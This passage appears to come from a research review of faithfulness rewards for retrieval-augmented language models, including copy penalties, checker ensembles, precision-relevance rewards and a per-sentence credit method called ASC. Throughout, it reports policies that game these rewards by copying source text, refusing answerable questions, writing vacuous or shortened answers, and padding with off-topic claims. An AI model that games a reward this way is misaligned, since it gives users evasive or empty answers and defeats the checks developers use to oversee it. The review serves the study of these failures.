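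The favourable theorem doesn't apply either, because usefulness has an upper limit when a question has a complete answer, and the errors of a faithfulness score depend on usefulness. They are largest for copied, empty and evasive answers. The researchers give a simple example of such dependence, in which a light-tailed error occurs only in answers of middling quality. Nearly all the answers with extreme scores are then middling, however strictly one selects by score.

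The theorem also shows only that a bad policy exists, not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not test entailment checkers.

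### A penalty on copying

The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the answer's copy share c(y) from its reward:

$$R'(y) = R(y) - \lambda\, c(y)$$

Pham and colleagues set the copying penalty λ to the checker's acceptance rate for copied sentences minus its rate for sentences the model wrote itself, both measured on the original model's answers to the training questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, λ was 0.071. If these rates stay fixed, copying a sentence gives no more reward on average than writing one.

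The penalty reduced copying but did not discourage refusals. A refusal contains hardly any copied words, so one that the checker accepts gets a reward of 1, while a perfect verbatim answer gets 0.929. Three quarters of the way through training, Qwen3.5-9B was refusing 69.3% of the ASQA questions. It refused 79.7% over all five question sets, and about 94 to 95% on ELI5 and ExpertQA. Most of its vacuous sentences were probably refusals too, because a sentence such as "The passages do not answer this question" needs no support from the passages.

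The model did very well on the usual measures of faithfulness. Gemma-4-31B, the independent judge, found errors in only 0.9% of its authored sentences, down from 4.7% before training and the lowest rate of any method tested on this model. But when two judge models compared whole answers, the copy-penalized answers won only 34.8% and 30.8% of comparisons with the original models' answers, averaged over all four trained models.

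The results for the Llama models were better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the copy share fell by more than half, the error rate of authored sentences fell from 17.9% to 12.2%, and supported authored sentences rose from 1.06 to 1.41 per answer. The model refused only slightly more often, but its answers were 21% shorter and its exact match on ASQA fell from 35.1 to 28.2. A developer who cared mainly about reducing copying might accept those drawbacks.

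The researchers argue that a larger λ would only push models further from the passages. They did not test a smaller one or add a separate penalty for refusals. A refusal penalty could discourage justified refusals too, unless a separate check established whether the passages contained the answer.

### Combining several checkers

An ensemble combines the scores of several models instead of using one. The method relies on underspecification, meaning the training data don't fully determine how a model will behave on unfamiliar text. As a result, models that are equally accurate on ordinary examples may make different mistakes elsewhere. Text that gets an undeserved high score from one may get a low score from the others.

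Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks with scoring models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. For each task and size, they pretrained five models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 models. Within each group, accuracy on ordinary validation data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points.

But each model scored the texts it had picked higher than other models did. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts. The average score it gave rose from 0.67 for a single sample to 2.88. Models pretrained from other seeds gave the same picks an average of 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared.

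The researchers compared four ways of combining five scores. The table applies them to two invented cases in which the text is actually bad:

| Scores from five models | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 from all five | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last two rules are more cautious and penalize disagreement, but no rule helps when all the models make the same mistake.

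Ensembles improved results on the tasks that used human preferences. When a single 3-billion-parameter scorer picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, a larger scoring model rated its pick above a summary from the original summarizer 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed and 90.0% for those with different pretraining seeds. The cautious rules did not help further at this size, since taking the minimum gave 88.3%. The larger model learned from the same preference data, so it may share some of the scorers' mistakes, but a separate language model also preferred the ensembles' choices.

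In reinforcement learning, ensembles made reward hacking less common but did not eliminate it. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied. In the dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.

The results were weakest on the task closest to faithfulness rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues trained entailment checkers with 87 to 91% validation accuracy and used them as rewards for a model that summarized XSum articles. Ensembles improved the results only slightly, and using different pretraining seeds made little difference. With every checker, alone or in an ensemble, summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. They suspect that training against any of the checkers leads the model to write less because that is such a simple way to score well.

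One XSum article shows why the checkers agree. It reports that the footballer Sam Sodje, 37, and three of his brothers denied fraudulent trading charges connected with a charity, that the alleged offences took place between 2008 and 2014, and that the brothers are due to stand trial in July. The summary "Some brothers have denied fraud" omits almost all of this, but the article supports what it does say. Any competent checker would accept it, so an ensemble can't correct an objective that doesn't penalize omissions.

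Ensembles are better suited to checker error. In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, for example, the empty phrase "the document discusses" scored well with four of six checkers. The minimum of the six scores would probably have been low, but the median would still have been high. The entailment checkers in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles all shared an architecture and training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much mixing different kinds of checker would help.

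### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to put more of what a reader wants into the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer open questions without a given source. A language model broke each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. If an answer contains T claims, of which F are supported, the reward is

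$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than a reference answer}]$$

An answer whose only claim is supported scores 1/2 = 0.50 on the first term, while one with 50 supported claims out of 60 scores 50/61 = 0.82. Precision alone would rank the first answer higher. Chen and colleagues add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also makes very short answers less attractive. An answer with no claims scores 0. The incentive fades as answers get longer, since 10 supported claims out of 10 score 0.91 and 50 out of 50 score 0.98.

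The second term rewards detail. With λ = 0.01, it adds 0.007 for one supported claim and 0.039 for 50. With λ = 0.1, it adds ten times as much. For the third term, the original model writes its own answer and judges whether the new one is better. If it is, the reward rises by μ = 0.1.

The relevance term addresses a problem from an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details about his work were not readily available, and that it could provide information about immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, so the answer was detailed and accurate but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

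The same thing happens when the model has a source. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case where the retrieved text gave the correct answer, "Rob Davies". The model cited the right document and described the Department of Trade and Industry fluently, but never named him. The training reward was a fixed weighted sum that included citation support and correctness. Because citing relevant evidence is easier than extracting the exact answer, a policy can earn the citation reward while neglecting correctness.

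#### Matching the length of preference pairs

Chen and colleagues also tried DPO. They sampled ten answers per question and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided the difference was more than 0.1 and their lengths were within 10% of each other. Without the length condition, the more accurate answer would usually be the shorter one, and the model would learn to write less.

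The condition seems to have worked, since the trained model's answers contained slightly more supported claims than the original's (25.7 compared with 23.5). Precision rose by 22.8 points. But the trained model's answers won only 37.8% of GPT-4o's helpfulness comparisons. When Pham and colleagues matched pairs for copying, the copy share still rose. In both cases, the matching controlled for one difference between the answers, but training could still amplify others.

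#### Results with each part of the reward

The researchers then trained with GRPO and different combinations of the three terms. Win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. All figures are averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
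| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues' main model uses only precision and relevance, with the detail term switched off. Its hallucination rate was 23.1 points lower than the original model's, its win rate was above half, and its answers still contained 23% more supported claims. The precision-only version also wrote more supported claims than the original, possibly because of the 1 in the denominator.

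The version with precision and detail has the highest precision in the table but the lowest win rate. The researchers found that it had added true but less relevant general statements to its answers. Developers who tracked only precision would have chosen this version. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by 15 points when the weight on detail stayed the same, but increasing that weight brought the win rate back below 50%.

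In a longer example about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the original model invented a founder, a riot and annual visitor numbers. The main trained model left these out and described the emergency department as one of the busiest in the city, which is vaguer but better than a made-up number. It also gave the hospital's address and founding date twice each, so its answer still contained some padding.

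The evidence is promising, but it comes entirely from automatic evaluation. The researchers scored the answers with a different implementation of the same fact-checking method and with a stronger judge than the one used in training. This guards against some errors specific to the training setup, but not against errors in the method itself. They acknowledge that they did no human validation and cite an estimated cost of $4 per answer for human fact-checking. The win rate also varied, from 65.2% on one question set to 47.1% on another.

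#### Adding or multiplying

Relevance was a separate bonus in this reward, so an irrelevant answer could still earn most of the points. F1@K instead combines its two goals with a harmonic mean, which is high only if both values are. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes this for the opposite problem, a reward that counts only coverage of rubric items and so leaves a lot of low-quality content unpenalized. It takes a weighted harmonic mean of coverage and precision, and counts a unit of the answer as precise only if it is correct and necessary.

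An answer with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.1 scores 0.55 on an equally weighted average but 0.18 on the harmonic mean, so a policy rewarded with the harmonic mean can't make up for poor coverage with perfect precision. Measuring coverage still requires a good list of what the answer should contain.

### Why the gaming moves

In Pham and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the KL penalty or with both penalties took at least one shortcut in about nine out of ten combinations of model and question set. The bridge answers show why a penalty on one quantity tends to have this effect. The table assumes an ideal checker, uses λ = 0.071 for the copy penalty, and gives only the first term of Chen and colleagues' reward, with the source in place of web evidence.

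| Answer | Share of supported sentences | With copy penalty | F/(T+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the wrong month | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A, month corrected | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A, last sentence deleted | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A, last sentence blurred | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| B, copied | 1 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| C, vague | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Several different answers share the top score, and a penalty on copying removes only B from that group. Averaging five ideal checkers would not change the first column. A KL penalty doesn't change these scores either, but it favours whichever top-scoring answer the original model was already likely to write. The formula F/(T+1) separates the corrected answer from deletion, copying and vagueness, but it gives the blurred version the same score as the correct one.

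The relevance term could separate those two because it compares whole answers, and a reader who wants to know when the bridge will reopen would prefer the answer that gives the month. But language models used as judges have biases, such as a tendency to prefer longer answers, so a heavily weighted relevance term could reward padding.

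## Can a reward pay only for supported sentences that the model writes itself?

A bonus on the whole answer makes every sentence in it more likely, and a penalty makes every sentence less likely, whichever sentence earned it. Scoring each sentence separately, as Nie and colleagues did for reasoning steps, lets training make one sentence more likely and its neighbour less likely. It also makes it possible to give no credit for copied or empty sentences.

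### Earlier rewards for single sentences

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained three reward models on errors that people had marked in answers to ASQA questions. One scored the relevance of each part of a sentence, another scored whether the passages supported each sentence, and the third scored the completeness of the whole answer. When they left out the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and copied a lot of text from the passages. The completeness score rose sharply while the support score fell slightly, so the completeness reward was probably the main cause of the copying. In a sample of 20 of its mistakes, the support model often misjudged sentences that heavily reworded the passages, which creates an incentive for a policy to stay close to their wording.

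*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses an entailment checker instead. A sentence gets +0.2 if the passages it cites support it and −0.2 if they don't, and the training algorithm assigns this reward to the sentence's last token. Each citation also gets +0.2 or −0.2 depending on whether it helps support its sentence, as does each expected fact depending on whether the answer contains it.

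Because these rewards are summed, adding a sentence with probability p of passing changes the support reward by 0.2(2p − 1) on average, which is a gain whenever p is above one half. If the reward were instead the share of supported sentences, the new sentence would raise it on average only if it were more likely to pass than the average of the others. A sum therefore discourages short answers, but it also gives +0.2 for every additional copied sentence.

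Reinforcement learning alone raised the share of ASQA sentences supported by their citations from 74.8% to 76.3%, compared with 75.8% when the model received the same rewards as one total at the end of the answer. The best version, which was first trained on the highest-scoring samples, reached 77.8% on ASQA and raised the share on ELI5 from 49.7% to 60.9%. Huang and colleagues did not measure copying, but they noticed that the answers had become more extractive, so some of the improvement may have come from copying.

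Other rewards score units smaller than a sentence. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), the policy splits its own answer into single statements and judges how truthful and informative each is. *FARCA* (2026) averages the scores of the facts in a model's reasoning, so reasoning with one safe fact can score as high as reasoning with ten. *Think&Cite* (2024) uses entailment scores for citations to guide a search over partly written answers. Pham and colleagues point out that the closest earlier rewards never check whether a sentence is copied.

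### The credit for one sentence

Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which Pham and colleagues propose in their October 2026 preprint, adds that check to GRPO. A sentence has to pass three tests:

- **Copying:** its copy share is below one half.
- **Vacuity:** the checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- **Support:** the checker gives it a probability p above 0.5 when it sees the passages.

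A sentence that fails any test earns 0. A sentence that passes all three earns

$$r = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5} = 1 + \log_2 p$$

The credit is 0 at the threshold and 1 when the checker's score is 1. A sentence scored 0.51 gets 0.03, one at 0.75 gets 0.58 and one at 0.99 gets 0.99. The ordinary faithfulness score would give all three the same credit. The only extra computation is one more run of the checker, on the question alone, for each authored sentence.

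Next, ASC compares each sentence with all the sentences that the policy sampled for the same question, across all eight answers. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their credits, the advantage of sentence s is

$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of the sentence gets this advantage instead of the answer's.

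Suppose a group contains only the four sentences below.

| Sentence | Checker's p, with passages | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own words, clearly supported | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1.65 |
| Own words, barely supported | 0.60 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Copied | 0.99 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Vacuous | 0.95 | 0 | −0.80 |

The mean credit is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.35. If the four sentences formed one answer, its ordinary score would be 1, the maximum. Under ASC, training makes only the clearly supported sentence more likely. The barely supported sentence becomes slightly less likely, even though the passages support it, because its credit is just below the mean.

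A copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest advantage in its group, −μ/(σ + ε), because no credit can be lower than 0 and the advantage formula keeps the order of the credits. This advantage is negative whenever at least one sentence earned credit. If none did, every advantage is 0 and the reward has no effect. Ordinary GRPO would make the same copied sentence more likely if the rest of its answer scored well.

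The token that ends the answer gets an advantage of 0, so ASC doesn't directly reward stopping early. Training that makes a good additional sentence more likely also makes stopping before that sentence less likely, which probably explains why answers tended to get longer.

### The bridge answers under ASC

Suppose the question is "Why is the Harrow bridge closed, and when will it reopen?", and answers A, B and C form one group. With an ideal checker, the advantages are:

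| Sentence | Ordinary GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| A's three correct sentences | −1.41 | +0.87 |
| A's sentence with the wrong month | −1.41 | −1.15 |
| B's copied sentence | +0.71 | −1.15 |
| C's "A bridge was closed." | +0.71 | −1.15 |
| C's "Repairs are planned." | +0.71 | +0.87 |

ASC reverses the ranking of the three answers and separates the error in A from the correct sentences around it. But the vacuity test catches only sentences that the question alone implies, so other vague sentences can still get full credit. For example, "Repairs are planned" gets as much credit as A's sentence about the cracked cable. B's sentence gets the lowest advantage even though it correctly answers half of the question.

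### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained the four Qwen and Llama models from their penalty experiments on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested the models on those two sets and on ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, which they had not used in training. This gives 20 combinations of model and question set. They added ExpertQA only after all training runs had finished, so they could not have tuned anything to it.

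They compared ASC with the KL and copy penalties and with a plain sentence reward, which gives 1 to each supported sentence and 0 to each unsupported one. The sentence reward compares sentences within a group as ASC does, but without the copy and vacuity tests. All methods used the same KL penalty. The table gives averages over the five question sets before training, with the sentence reward, and with ASC, in that order.

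| Model | Error rate of authored sentences (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7 / 3.1 / 2.9 | 2.2 / 2.2 / 3.0 | 28.1 / 30.9 / 22.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0 / 4.5 / 5.4 | 2.2 / 2.4 / 3.0 | 29.8 / 32.9 / 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 / 10.7 / 10.9 | 1.1 / 1.0 / 1.6 | 38.0 / 42.6 / 24.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9 / 14.7 / 16.1 | 0.9 / 0.9 / 1.6 | 40.3 / 49.8 / 24.5 |

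In the median combination, ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences by 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. It was the only method that improved both in all 20 combinations. It never increased copying, refusals or vacuous sentences relative to the original model. Errors fell slightly more on the three held-out question sets than on the other two.

ASC differs from the other methods more clearly in how much the models still wrote in their own words than in error rate. The other methods lowered the error rate by 31 to 36% in the median combination, and the sentence reward reached a lower rate than ASC on three of the four models. But models trained with the sentence reward copied more than the original model in every combination. Judging sentences separately doesn't remove the incentive to copy, because copied sentences still pass the checker more often.

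A developer who chose between the methods by ordinary faithfulness scores would have rejected ASC and missed its advantage. ASC's answers averaged 90.6, up from 83.5 before training, but the average was 92.7 with the KL penalty and 92.2 with the sentence reward.

### Checks by people and other models

Gemma-4-31B, the independent judge used to measure the error rates, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 against human labels, compared with 0.75 for the checker used in the reward. The judge still makes many mistakes.

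Two annotators therefore checked one randomly chosen authored sentence from each model's answer to each of 250 ELI5 questions, without knowing which model had written it. They found 24.8% of the sentences unsupported after training Llama-3.1-8B with ASC, compared with 33.2% before, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). This is a reduction of about 25%, while Gemma's figures for the same model and question set show a 38% reduction, so Gemma may overstate the improvement.

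When two judge models compared whole answers, they rated ASC's and the original model's about equal, although ASC's contained more supported sentences and fewer errors. Gemma preferred ASC's answers in 51.0% of comparisons and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did so in 49.1%, with ties counted as half. The sentence reward did almost as well against the original model, at 49.5% with Gemma and 48.0% with Mistral.

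The annotators compared 75 pairs of answers and preferred ASC's in 22 and the original model's in 12. The rest were ties. If they had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. ASC's answers also conveyed slightly more of the key points in the reference answers, 46.8% compared with 45.0% for the original model and 42.0% with the KL penalty alone.

### Removing one part at a time

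The researchers also retrained Qwen3.5-9B with one part of ASC removed or replaced. These are averages over the five question sets:

| Version | Error rate (%) | Supported authored sentences | Copy share (%) | Vacuous share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| Full ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| Without the copy test | 2.5 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
| Without the vacuity test | 4.0 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
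| Same credit for every sentence that passes | 3.5 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 12.8 |
| One advantage for the whole answer | 4.0 | 3.3 | 25.1 | 18.3 |

Without the copy test, the model copied more than it had before training. Compared with full ASC, it had a lower error rate but wrote fewer supported sentences of its own (2.6 per answer instead of 3.0).

The vacuity test mattered most on ExpertQA. Without it, the error rate was 7.5%, twice the rate with full ASC and above the original model's 6.2%. The researchers do not explain why removing a test for empty sentences should produce more false ones, and the reason is not obvious.

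Giving the same credit to every sentence that passes raised the error rate on all five question sets, so the logarithmic formula seems to help. Using a single advantage for the whole answer made the model write more, but less reliably. In a separate analysis, the researchers calculated both kinds of advantage from the same credits and found that their correlation with a held-out checker's verdicts was 0.07 for whole answers and 0.21 for sentences. Sentence-level advantages are therefore better, but they still track support only weakly.

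The full method had two training runs on this model, and the version with equal credit had three. The other versions had one each, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

### Close paraphrase and off-topic sentences

All of this evidence comes from one recent preprint, whose largest model has 9 billion parameters. No independent replication or published criticism seems to exist yet. The design of the credit also creates three weaknesses.

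The copy test compares strings of words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. The checker accepts close paraphrases more readily than free rewording, and the graded credit rises with the checker's confidence, so ASC still gives a policy some incentive to stay close to the source's wording. Even so, the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations, and the share of authored sentences just below the copying threshold fell from 11.3% to 9.2%. Longer or less restrained training might give a different result.

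The tests also depend on the checker. The copy test stops the mistaken sentence "The council found a crack in one cable" only because six of its eight words come from a single run of words in the source. If the model reworded the mistake and the checker accepted it, the sentence would earn credit. The vacuity test could help against empty phrases such as "the document discusses", but only if the checker also accepts them when given only the question.

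None of the tests measures whether a sentence helps answer the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this problem in another reward, based on counts of supported and total claims. The reward's relevance term contributed so little that true but off-topic "filler" claims received as much reward as relevant ones.

One of Pham and colleagues' published examples suggests that ASC has a similar weakness. The question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, and the passage said that the state does not tax winnings from its own lottery. The models trained with the KL and copy penalties wrongly replied that the passage did not contain the answer. The ASC model answered correctly and included the federal withholding rules, but then added a sentence unrelated to tax, saying that jackpot winners can choose between cash and 30 annual payments. The necessity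 check in *Eat Your Precision*, which counts only content that the answer needs, would be one way to withhold credit from that sentence.

### Questions the source cannot answer

ASC discourages refusals even when they are justified. A sentence such as "The passages do not contain the answer" usually earns no credit, because the checker either rejects it or accepts it based on the question alone. After training, Qwen3.5-9B refused 0.2% of questions, down from 4.9%.

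Most of the original models' refusals were correct, but the ASC models answered most of those questions anyway. Gemma found errors in 5.5% of the sentences the models wrote themselves in these answers, which is not especially high. But it generally preferred the original refusals, and ASC's answers won only 32.3% of 181 comparisons. If someone asked who designed the Harrow bridge, a model trained this way could earn full credit for describing the cracked cable instead. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals, but they have not tested this.
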